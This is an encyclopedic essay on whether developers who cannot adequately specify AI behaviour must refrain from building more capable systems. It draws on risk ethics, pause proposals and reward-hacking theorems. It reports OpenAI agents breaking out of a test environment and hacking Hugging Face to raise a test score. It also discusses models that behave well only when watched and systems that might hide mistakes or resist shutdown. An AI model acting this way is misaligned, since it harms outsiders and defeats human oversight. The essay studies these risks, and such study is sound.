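# Whether Developers Who Cannot Specify an AI System's Behaviour Must Refrain from Building More Capable AI

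## What it means to specify an AI system's behaviour, and the argument for refraining

A specification is a statement of how an AI system should behave. It can be a formula or a long document in plain English, and companies that train AI models generally work from both. Many people, including senior researchers at those companies, doubt that anyone can yet write a specification good enough for the systems the companies plan to build next. Some critics conclude from this that a developer who cannot adequately specify how a powerful AI system should behave has no moral right to build it. The debate is mostly about frontier developers, the companies and laboratories that build the most capable models of their time. In 2026 those are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others in the United States and China.

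### Formulas and documents

The older way to specify behaviour is to write down a mathematical objective, a number that developers can calculate from what the system does, such as the points won in a game or the share of software tests that a program passes. Training then repeatedly adjusts the system to raise that number. As the physicist Aguirre observed in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024), once people can calculate how well a task has been done, they can probably train a machine to do it better than they do.

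But whatever the number leaves out has no effect on training. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on a measure without doing what its designers meant the measure to capture. OpenAI disclosed a case in July 2026. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents got out of a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

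Most of what people want from a general assistant, such as tact, honesty and knowing when to stop and ask, has no natural score. So developers also describe the behaviour they want in documents, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Giving a model the document does not make the model follow it, so developers have to use it in training. *An Alien Mind* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, describes two ways to do this. One is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, in which a grader, usually another AI model, compares the model's actions with the document and rewards those that fit. The other draws on what the model learned from the text it was first trained on. Developers add texts that encourage good behaviour, or steer the model towards the better-behaved characters it learned from that text.

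When a grader scores a model against a written specification, the model is trained on the score, not the document itself. The score has the same weakness as a formula, and it also reflects any misreadings by the grader. Pachocki considers this method very effective in the average case but brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covered. The effect of training on good examples can wear off for a different reason: enough later training on very hard goals can teach a model to bend its decent-seeming thoughts towards whatever achieves the goal.

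### Two gaps

Suppose a family wants to keep dog hair off the furniture. They make a rule that the dog may not lie on the sofa, and they teach it by scolding the dog whenever they catch it there. The dog starts sleeping on the beds instead. It learned the rule, but the rule didn't cover beds. This is a statement gap, a difference between what people want and what they have put into their specification.

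Now suppose the family comes home early and finds the dog on the sofa. The rule covered this case, but the dog learned only to stay off the sofa while someone was in the house. This is a training gap, a difference between the specification and what the trained animal (or system) does. A better rule would not close this gap, just as more scolding would not close the statement gap. The training gap is also harder to notice, since the dog behaves well whenever the family is watching. Pachocki has the same worry about AI, and thinks future models need to hold to human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them.

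Real incidents are harder to classify. During the Hugging Face break-in, Pachocki noted, the agents kept to a boundary against tricking people but took other actions that went against the spirit of the values OpenAI had taught them in other settings. He treats this as a failure to apply those lessons in a new situation, which makes it a training gap. But if only the *spirit* of the values ruled out those actions, some of the fault may lie in how the values were stated.

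An adequate specification, then, must cover the situations that matter, and its developers must be able to show that the system follows it. A system that happens to behave well does not meet this standard if nobody can demonstrate that it will continue to do so.

### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised this worry before the AI industry existed, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, May 1960). The paper begins with programs that IBM had developed to play checkers. Such a program judged a move by giving numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility. The learning version also reviewed past games and calculated which weights would have corresponded best to the games won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who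 had programmed it, using tactics that the programmer had not foreseen.

In checkers this does no damage, because the rules define winning completely. Wiener was concerned about activities whose rules do not fully define success. He imagined a machine that learned from war games to control real weapons. If the scoring of the games did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points but sacrifice the country's survival. In his other example, a bottle factory is programmed to maximise productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In both cases the machine does exactly what people told it to do, so both are statement gaps.

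Wiener told people to make certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This line is his most quoted, but its condition gets less attention: he was discussing machines that people cannot efficiently interfere with once started, because the action is too fast and irrevocable. A badly chosen objective can be survivable if someone regularly checks the results and can correct the machine. The demand for a good specification is therefore strictest where correction comes too late, and anyone who could guarantee a working off switch would have some claim to a looser standard. Wiener did not call for a halt, but he ended by doubting the assumption that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better.

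Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and produces nothing that people have not put into it. Its apparent intentions, he argued, are either the programmer's own, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones that follow from the programmer's rules (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*).

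Wiener had already rejected that last saying in May, and Samuel's reply only partly answers him. Wiener's bottle factory has no will either, and the owner's own instruction ruins him. If anything, Samuel's view makes the argument for refraining easier to state, because it puts all the responsibility on the person who wrote the instruction. His point about rules fits present models poorly. Pachocki describes them as "grown more than designed", since developers repeat a simple optimisation step on a vast amount of computing power and get a system whose overall workings nobody can fully describe. No programmer wrote the rules by which such a model derives one aim from another.

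Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, argued that history had shown Wiener's fears to be "largely unjustified" and pointed to the computer's large contribution to human progress. He was right about the computers of 1981, so anyone who revives Wiener's warning needs to explain why the next systems differ from them.

### The argument for refraining

The case has three premises.

- P1: A developer may build a system that could gravely harm others only with an adequate specification.
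- P2: Developers cannot give an adequate specification for systems more capable than today's.
- P3: Refraining is open to developers and is not itself a worse wrong.
- Conclusion: Developers must refrain from building such systems until they can give an adequate specification.

P1 is a moral claim about risk imposition, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm that they have not agreed to. It does not predict that harm will happen. The argument includes P3 because a duty lapses when nobody can carry it out, and may give way when carrying it out would do a greater wrong. Aguirre's view that people can get nearly all the benefits they really want from AI below the superhuman level gives P3 some support.

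P2 draws on unusually direct testimony. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. In the same week Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). These admissions carry some weight because both men work for companies that profit from building these systems.

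Neither admission amounts to P2. Pachocki was writing about speed, and Hubinger was writing about superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. P2 as worded also covers next year's slightly more capable model, where the evidence is more encouraging. Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The premise looks strong for systems far more capable than today's and rather weaker for the next model, and nobody can say at what level of capability between them it starts to hold.

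### What "refrain" can mean

People who agree that developers should refrain may mean different things by it. The strictest version is not training the system at all. A milder version is training it but keeping it in-house instead of deploying it. The Hugging Face case counts against relying on the milder version. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one of the two models involved was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A model that can get out of its test environment can harm outsiders before it is deployed.

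The remaining distinctions turn on what rivals do:

- In a unilateral stop, one developer ceases to build more capable models whatever its rivals do. The essay *A frontier AI company should shut down* proposes this for any one frontier company, partly for the signal it would send to governments; whether it would leave the world safer is in dispute.
- A conditional pause ends, or never starts, if rivals do not also stop. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, took this position at Davos in January 2026, when, as Lord Hunt recalled in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit.
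- A coordinated pause is one that developers or governments agree on and that binds all of them. Anthropic called for a global agreement of this kind, to pause or at least slow down, in June 2026, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

Some positions stop short of any of these. Company pledges such as Anthropic's scaling policy make further development conditional on safeguards. In the statement "Pacing the Frontier" of July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. The blogger Zvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the employees were not asking for a change of pace now.

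The argument applies to each developer separately, so on its plainest reading each must stop even if others continue. But the best-known advocates of stopping mostly address governments and ask for a coordinated stop.

### Who asks for what, and of whom

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Much of their argument rests on the gap between the behaviour developers train for and the behaviour they get. In a line quoted by Lawfare, they deny that developers can get the AI they want "just by training it to be nice and hoping".

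They address their demand to the governments of the major powers. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, on the book's website, calls for an international treaty banning superintelligence and argues that a ban in one country would be useless because development would continue elsewhere. They acknowledge that the ban would be broad, because nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds lie. Prevention, they write in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely".

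MIRI's governance team turned the demand into a draft US–China agreement in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need monitoring, and those above 10²⁴ would be illegal. Signatories would also have to move any cluster of more than 16 top-end AI chips (about $500,000 worth) into monitored facilities and accept restrictions on research into better training methods. As a last resort, the draft allows targeted military action against sites where someone is developing superintelligence.

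Aguirre cites an estimate that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, twenty times the draft's ceiling. MIRI's draft would therefore forbid new training runs at the scale of 2023, which goes further than the argument for refraining, since that argument covers only systems more capable than today's. The stricter limit is meant as a safety margin, because better algorithms keep lowering the amount of computing that a dangerous system needs.

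The *Statement on Superintelligence* is much shorter and calls for less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre co-founded, launched it on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. It is not addressed to anyone in particular, though only governments can impose a prohibition. It would not restrict ordinary AI models, unlike the institute's March 2023 letter, which called for a pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful than GPT-4.

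One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, denied that this was a ban in the usual sense. He called it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" in a comment printed in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). On that reading, the Statement comes close to P1 applied to superintelligence. The demand for public buy-in goes further than P1, since even a perfectly specified system would need the public's agreement.

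Dean Ball, a policy writer who later joined OpenAI, objected to the word "until". *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* reports that Ball would have stayed silent about a demand never to build superintelligence, but could not see how existing research could proceed under a rule of "until proven safe". Supporters answered that people called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". This answer is a fair defence of the Statement, which is a declaration of principle, but a weaker defence of the argument for refraining, which also sets a condition for resuming. If developers can only learn to specify more capable systems by building some of them, those who refrain may be unable to meet that condition.

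### Three replies

Critics of the argument mostly give one of three answers:

- Refraining would cost too much, in lost cures, lost wealth and weaker defences against other people's AI. This attacks P3, and the evidence that bears on it is largely economic.
- Refraining would change nothing, because someone else would build the system. This is the replacement excuse, the defence that an act is permissible because another person would otherwise do it. It attacks P1, and it calls for moral theory and for experiments on how people act when they believe that others will do the harm anyway.
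- Refraining would leave the field to less careful developers and so make things worse. This attacks P3 as well, and it depends on models of competition, on historical cases and on how the supposedly careful companies have behaved.

In practice, people combine these replies. Axios reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," and added that if China pulled ahead, nothing else would matter. He was combining the replacement excuse with the fear of a worse winner. A critic can give all three replies without disputing P2, and so can still agree that nobody knows how to specify what the companies are building.

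## When exposing other people to a risk is wrong

Read literally, P1 applies to any system that could gravely harm others, however small the chance. A rule that strict would forbid driving. Everyone has a right not to be killed by a motorist, and if that right also ruled out anything that slightly raised the chance of being killed, each resident could object to every car in town. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) concludes that such a rule would make human society impossible. P1 therefore needs to rest on a principle that permits driving but could still forbid a company from building something that might kill millions.

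A risk that leads to no harm may not wrong anybody. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) describes an argument by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry about workers who breathe a toxin that makes about a quarter of them seriously ill. Which workers fall ill depends on their existing physical condition. The 25% figure reflects what observers don't know, and being at risk does not itself harm a worker who stays healthy. Perry still thinks the employer can wrong all the workers, because people have an interest in being secure from harm as well as in not being harmed.

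If that is right, a lucky outcome does not excuse a reckless decision. Engineers who send a heavy load over a bridge with a 50% chance of collapsing have made a bad decision even if the bridge holds, and so has a developer whose reckless release happens to do no damage.

### Four ways to permit driving

One way to judge whether imposing a risk is wrong is to compare the expected value of the available acts. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the right act is the one with the highest total. Driving easily passes this test. For AI, a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people counts as 80 million expected deaths, so the benefits would have to be enormous to justify the risk. But if they were large enough, the developer could go ahead without an adequate specification, and P1 would be a rule of thumb at best.

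This method also gives no extra weight to avoiding disasters. It ranks a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die (0.0005 expected deaths) as better than a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies (0.001), although a cautious person might reasonably prefer the second. And it doesn't account for who bears the risk and who gains from it.

Rights theorists ask whether imposing a risk violates the rights of the person exposed to it. Robert Nozick raised this problem in 1974 and doubted that they could set a minimum probability below which a risk violates no right. People commonly think that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. Since they recognise no minimum size of harm, a minimum probability seems just as arbitrary. Judith Jarvis Thomson considered a right against high risks only, which would require such a minimum. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, defended a right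 against any imposed risk of harm. This right is compatible with ordinary life only if people may sometimes infringe it, perhaps if they pay compensation.

Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines both thresholds and compensation as possible solutions to that problem. But a big enough AI catastrophe could leave nobody to pay compensation or to receive it.

Steigleder proposes a right not to be exposed to risk without sufficient reasons, and he asks how generally banning or permitting each kind of risk would affect people. Banning some risks would cripple everyone's freedom to act, while permitting others would leave people's well-being too exposed. Driving is plausibly a risk that people must be free to take. Training frontier models seems different, since only a few companies do it and a ban would leave almost everyone else as free to act as before,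 though it might deprive them of products they would have liked. On this view, developers can't claim the general liberty that motorists have and must give reasons for exposing others to the risk.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson treats acceptable risks as a fair exchange. Ann may drive near Bob because Bob may drive near Ann, and both are better off than if neither could. People can exchange different kinds of risk and benefit, as long as the exchange is part of an equitable social system that benefits the person exposed. This seems to be the best account of why driving is acceptable, because it doesn't need an arbitrary numerical threshold and it explains why people resent one-sided risks.

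AI development currently does badly on Hansson's test. A farmer who never uses a chatbot faces the same risk of global catastrophe as the company's shareholders, but imposes no comparable risk on them in return. Developers can answer that the farmer will also benefit from new medicines and cheaper goods. This is the right kind of answer, but they would have to identify an arrangement that makes those benefits reach the farmer.

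### What each person could reject

Contractualists, following T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is right if it can be justified to every individual. They compare people's complaints one at a time and do not add them up, so no number of mild headaches outweighs one death. This leaves open whether a complaint about a risk of death is as strong as a complaint about death itself, or whether its strength should depend on the probability.

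Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argued for judging complaints before the outcome is known. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains and criticises his main example, in which a million children face a fatal virus and there are three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
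- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children in full health but does nothing for 1,000 whose names are known.

About 1,000 children will die with Vaccine 2. Anyone who judges after the outcome will choose Vaccine 1, because a dead child has a much stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. But if full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, then beforehand Vaccine 2 has an expected value of 9.99 for each child and Vaccine 1 only 8. Frick can therefore tell every family that Vaccine 2 was the best bet for their own child, whereas nobody could say this about Vaccine 3 to the families of the 1,000.

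Judging a risk after its outcome is known again pushes us towards forbidding ordinary activities such as flying, because somebody will eventually die in a plane crash and that person's complaint outweighs any passenger's interest in a cheap flight. Fried (2011), in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?*, argues that principles that ignore how many people are affected would rule out all action if people extended them to ordinary risky conduct.

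Frick's view avoids this but has another problem. Rüger imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must choose whether he shoots Zeta, whose box is weak and who would die, or fires at the other 25, who would survive behind stronger glass but be disfigured, leaving each at 9.5. A contractualist would save Zeta. If the boxes are opaque, nobody knows who is in the weak one. Each hostage's prospects are then about 9.62 if the villain shoots the weak box and 9.52 if he fires at the others, so Frick's view requires letting the person in the weak box die. Rüger sees no reason why opaque glass should make that difference, and this objection seems right. A developer shouldn't get a more lenient test merely because it doesn't know whom its system will hurt.

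Frick's approach is more plausible for a risk of killing everyone, since such a risk singles nobody out, but it doesn't clearly support P1. For a healthy woman who expects to live another fifty years, a 1% chance of death shortens her expected life by half a year, which gives her a serious complaint. But a man of the same age with a fatal disease might have a 10% chance of a cure, and so of another fifty years, if the system arrives soon. Refraining would reduce his expected life by about five years, so his complaint is stronger. The verdict therefore depends on how much people would lose by waiting, which is an empirical question.

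### Two acts under the limit

Making P1 absolute to avoid this weighing would still leave open how it applies under uncertainty. Some critics in 2026 do take an absolute position, holding that building such systems is wrong whatever the consequences. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sees three options for an absolute duty. It could forbid every act with any chance of breaking it, which would rule out nearly everything, or only acts that are certain to break it, in which case it would never apply. The third option is to forbid acts whose chance of breaking it exceeds some limit between those extremes.

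*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) identifies a problem with limits on acceptable risk. In Tarsney's retelling of its example, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and only shooting a skier will save that skier's victims. The example assumes that you may kill a deliberate attacker but must never kill an innocent person, and you aren't sure that the skiers know what they are doing.

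Suppose the limit on the chance of killing an innocent person is 1%, and each of two skiers independently has a 0.9% chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one alone but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.991², or about 1.8%.

The same arithmetic applies to a series of model releases. If each has an independent 0.9% chance of causing a catastrophe, no single release breaks the 1% rule, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 8.6% after ten releases, 36% after fifty and just over 50% after 77. Five companies with ten releases each would also reach a combined 36%, even if each company kept every release under the limit.

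Independence is a strong assumption. If the danger comes from one flaw that all the models share, the total may stay close to 0.9%, and each safe release is some evidence that the flaw isn't there. But later models are more capable, so each may well be riskier than the last. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Even so, a limit on each release does not usefully limit the total unless the risks overlap almost completely.

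Neither of the two main replies to Jackson and Smith helps developers much. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, argue that moral constraints protect individual people, so we should not add the risk to one skier to the risk to the other. This is a good reply in the skiers' case, but a developer's releases endanger the same people each time, so each of them faces the whole 8.6% risk.

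Tarsney himself would assess each choice separately and accept whatever combination results. He admits that, strangely, you may then shoot both skiers with a single bullet only if you could also have shot them separately. Likewise, a developer may carry out all ten releases if it could stop after any of them, but not if it has to commit to all ten in advance, although carrying out all ten exposes the public to the same risk either way.

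No one has shown where the limit should be, either. Tarsney derives one from a principle of rational choice, but in the simplest cases it is 50%. He concedes that this seems far too lax for a judge who might be punishing an innocent person. An absolutist could drop the limit and forbid only *intended* harm, which people can more easily be sure of avoiding. But that rule would not forbid AI developers from risking a catastrophe, since none of them intends one.

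The simplest fix is to apply the risk limit to the whole series of releases. A developer that planned ten releases under a total limit of 1% could then impose a risk of about 0.1% with each.

### Unknown odds, lasting harm and no consent

These calculations require known odds. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, notes that strictly speaking, the odds are known only for textbook devices such as fair dice and coins. A system more capable than any yet built has no record of failures from which to estimate them. But the duty still applies when the odds are unknown. Steigleder deliberately defines risk so that his right covers dangers whose probability nobody can state.

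When a developer does estimate the risk, outsiders have to allow for the chance that the estimate is wrong. Suppose the developer estimates the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that the analysis is faulty, in which case the real risk is 10%. The overall risk is then about 0.6%, six times the developer's estimate. Hansson makes the same point without numbers, arguing that for people who aren't experts, the possibility that the experts are mistaken may be most of the risk.

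A record without catastrophes is also only limited evidence that releases are safe. If each release carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, there would still be more than a one-in-three chance that a hundred releases would all be safe. The chance of an unbroken safe record would fall below 5% only after about 300 releases.

The stakes also affect how much proof is enough. Hansson imagines checking a revolver and finding it empty. He could fairly say he knows it is unloaded and still refuse to let someone point it at his head and pull the trigger. His evidence is the same, but a mistake would now kill him. This is a good reason for the second half of the definition of an adequate specification, which requires that developers can *show* that the system follows it, though a few tests may be enough for a program that recommends films.

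Irreversible harm calls for more caution, but irreversibility can't be the whole test. Every road death is irreparable for the person who dies, so a ban on all irreparable harm would again forbid driving. In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, Hayenhjelm (2018) looks for a principle that would prevent catastrophes without halting desirable progress. Part of her answer is that people must not risk harm that exceeds what anyone could realistically repair. After a fatal crash, society can still look after the family, redesign the junction and change the law, but nobody could respond in these ways after human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI systems.

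If imposing a risk required the consent of everyone exposed to it, any resident could veto all driving, and the result, according to the encyclopedia entry, would be "a society of stalemates". Some philosophers ask what people would accept if they didn't know their own place in society. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, and John Harsanyi thought they would maximise expected utility. These two principles would give very different answers about AI, and meeting either one is not the same as getting people's actual consent.

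Still, the lack of consent carries some moral weight. Someone who dislikes traffic can drive less or move somewhere quieter, but nobody can opt out of a global catastrophe. When the people exposed cannot refuse or leave, the next best thing is for institutions accountable to them to decide whether to take the risk, and a company's board is not accountable to the public.

### What a precautionary rule adds

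The precautionary principle is narrower in law than in everyday use. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992 and the European Union's treaties, it applies where scientists have reasonable grounds to suspect a danger but can't yet prove it. Governments may then act against the danger, and often should.

The principle usefully corrects a habit of science. Researchers try above all not to announce effects that aren't real, so they demand strong proof. An airline that suspects an engine fault has more reason to fear missing a real fault, so it delays the flight. The principle lets governments treat AI the same way, so developers can't justify continuing merely by saying that nobody has proved the danger.

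*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) applies the principle to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with humanlike flexibility across all kinds of task. Klotz thinks the principle puts the burden of proof on developers to show that the risks are manageable, but doesn't amount to a prohibition. He is suspicious of general intelligence on evolutionary grounds. Horseshoe crabs have lasted 450 million years without it, while humans, after about 300,000, already have several ways to wipe themselves out. This is weak evidence about software, but there are more direct reasons to put the burden of proof on developers, such as their own admissions that they haven't solved alignment.

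A stronger version of the principle would forbid every course of action that might lead to a catastrophe until someone proves it safe. Building advanced AI might lead to a catastrophe, but so might refraining, if the world then faces a pandemic that the AI would have stopped or if a more reckless developer builds it first. The rule would therefore forbid both, even though developers must do one or the other. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this objection to strong versions of the principle in general.

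If extinction is infinitely bad, any option with even a tiny chance of it has an expected value of minus infinity. If building and refraining both carry such a chance, we can't rank them by expected value, even if one is a thousand times more likely to cause extinction.

The legal version avoids the contradiction because it permits and encourages precautions without forbidding every risky course. A strict version can avoid it too, if it puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a new danger and not on whoever fails to remove an old one. That fits common moral opinion, since most people judge a poisoner more harshly than someone who doesn't donate to a hospital. But this version depends on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, because caution alone would not settle the matter. Anyone who rejects that distinction will want to compare the two risks directly.

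### Parents, lawmakers and employers

P1, which forbids creating something powerful without an adequate specification, seems too broad if it is permissible to have children, pass laws and hire people. Parents can't specify how a child will behave, and now and then a child grows up to be a murderer. Lawmakers pass statutes that don't cover every case, and employers hire people on contracts that leave most of the job unstated.

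Part of the answer is that other people can correct these failures. Courts interpret vague statutes, and parliaments amend them. Employers can dismiss bad employees. Children are weak and closely supervised for many years. Engineers also rely on correction. Car makers tested air bags on dummies of many sizes before introducing them widely around 1990, but the bags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly slightly. Engineers then studied real accidents and greatly reduced the injuries. The original specification was inadequate, but it is hard to say that the car makers did wrong by selling air bags. Wiener's warning was specifically about machines that people cannot interrupt in time.

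Scale also matters. One bad employee can usually harm only a limited number of people, and colleagues with different faults may notice. But a company can run a very large number of copies of one model, all with the same flaws. Safety engineers face the same problem with backup equipment. For example, three valves that each fail one time in a thousand will all fail together more than one time in a billion if the same fire can destroy all three. Speed adds to the risk, because software agents can do damage before anyone has read their logs, whereas a law takes months to pass and years to have its full effect.

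Parents also differ from developers in that people have raised children billions of times, so everyone has a fair idea of how badly it can go. There is no such history for the first system at a new level of capability.

These replies work for parents and most employers, but less well for lawmakers, who can start wars and whose mistakes can be vast and permanent. But lawmakers have some claim to act for the people they endanger, and many people think going to war needs a much higher standard of justification than passing an ordinary statute, which is what P1 would lead us to expect.

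The replies also weaken P1. If correctability excuses the employer, it also excuses a developer whose system people can reliably watch, stop and retrain, so P1 doesn't cover every powerful model. How far this exception reaches depends on the system. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall the copies that others have downloaded, even if the model is far from superhuman. And a capable enough system might hide its mistakes or resist being switched off. The developer would also still need one specification, "Let people correct you", and would have to show that the system follows it. That specification is much shorter than a full account of good behaviour, and perhaps easier to satisfy.

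### A better P1

The original premise is too broad, because it covers correctable systems, and too vague about the size of the risk. A more defensible version would be:

- P1 (revised): A developer may build a system that could do grave harm to people who have not accepted the risk, on a scale that nobody could repair, only if it can show one of two things: that an adequate specification keeps the combined risk from its whole series of systems very low, or that people can catch and correct the system's failures before they do such harm.

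Somebody other than the developer should decide what counts as "very low", since the developer gains most from a lenient answer. Someone who judges risks strictly by expected value will still reject the premise when the benefits are large enough. For everyone else, the premise makes P2 harder to establish, because critics now have to argue that developers of more capable systems can provide neither an adequate specification nor reliable correction.

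## What mathematical results say about incomplete specifications

So far, the evidence for P2 is mostly admissions by people in the industry. A proof that nobody can adequately specify a more capable system would be much stronger evidence, and several theorems seem to come close. Each describes a simplified world in which a machine pursues a proxy, an objective that stands in for what people want. The algebra is sound, but people disagree about whether language models, which developers train on human text and written rules, resemble the machines in the proofs.

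### Leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a person who gives a robot an incomplete objective. They assumed that:

- The person values several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better.
- The robot's proxy covers only some of these attributes, and rises with each one it covers.
- All the attributes draw on a shared, limited stock of resources.
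- The robot keeps going until the proxy is as high as those resources allow.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a numerical example with two attributes that could describe a school. The school has 20 teaching hours a week and values exam results and curiosity equally. Reaching level *x* in either takes 2ˣ hours, so each extra point doubles the time needed. The head tells an AI system to raise exam results but forgets to mention curiosity.

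| Exam results | Hours on exams | Hours on curiosity | Curiosity | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 18 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 6 |
| 3.32 | 10 | 10 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.25 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 4.25 |

The school gains until the system has split its hours equally. After that, each hour moved to exams does more harm than good, but exam results still rise, so the system keeps moving hours and the school ends up worse off than when it began.

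In the table, curiosity can't fall below zero. If it could, because pupils could come to hate learning, the system would keep trading it for better exam results. With curiosity at −10, exam results would have risen only to 4.32, and the total would be about −5.7.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this. Suppose that pushing the world far enough in any direction must either exhaust the available resources or make things very bad (a condition called compactness). Then, with any incomplete proxy, the robot eventually drives total value to or below any given level, however low, provided that some attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough. Choosing the proxy's attributes more cleverly doesn't help if the proxy still omits at least one.

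The proviso matters because, as Neth points out, a school that started at level 2 in both subjects, with a total of 4, would finish at 4.25 and be slightly better off. The compactness condition also seems too strong, since it excludes any limit on how bad things can get. Neth offers a more believable condition, which is that some unmentioned attribute is currently above its minimum, and letting it fall to the minimum would leave the world worse than it is today, whatever else improved. Breathable air is an obvious candidate. Under this condition, maximising the proxy still ends badly, but the result doesn't establish how soon the decline begins.

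Reinforcement learning on a narrow score, such as the share of software tests passed, fits the mathematical model fairly well. A document like Anthropic's constitution fits less well, because it can include an instruction to respect concerns that nobody has listed. Developers also stop training long before a score reaches its highest possible value.

### Slightly wrong proxies

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer who names everything people value can still fail if the proxy gives those attributes the wrong weights. In the paper's example, an AI system runs a restaurant and scores its plans on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it weights meals too heavily, the highest-scoring plan may be to serve as many cheap meals as possible and give up on satisfaction entirely.

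In a world that varies continuously, a proxy for human values can match them as closely as you like in all but a tiny fraction of cases and still give its highest score to the outcome that people like least. The proof constructs such a proxy by taking the true values and adding a very thin spike in the score at the worst outcome. Random tests will probably miss the spike, but a powerful enough optimiser will find it.

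This means that a high pass rate can't by itself show that a system is safe, which bears on the second half of the definition of an adequate specification. But Cross and colleagues stress that they proved only that such proxies exist. They call their spiked example unnatural and don't estimate how often training would produce anything like it.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as unhackable, and so completely safe to optimise, if no change in behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Suppose a homeowner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. If she asks a robot to clean only the attic and bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because cleaning one more of those rooms gains her a point and neglecting the kitchen loses her at most one. If she mentions only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because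 it ranks a clean attic alone (worth one point to her) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (worth two).

Even the better instruction fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on the two-room proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. If it cleans the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen every time, it scores only 0.9 but is worth 1.9. Skalse and colleagues proved that when a system can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward ranks all behaviour equally. But useful unhackable proxies always exist when the list of possible behaviours is finite.

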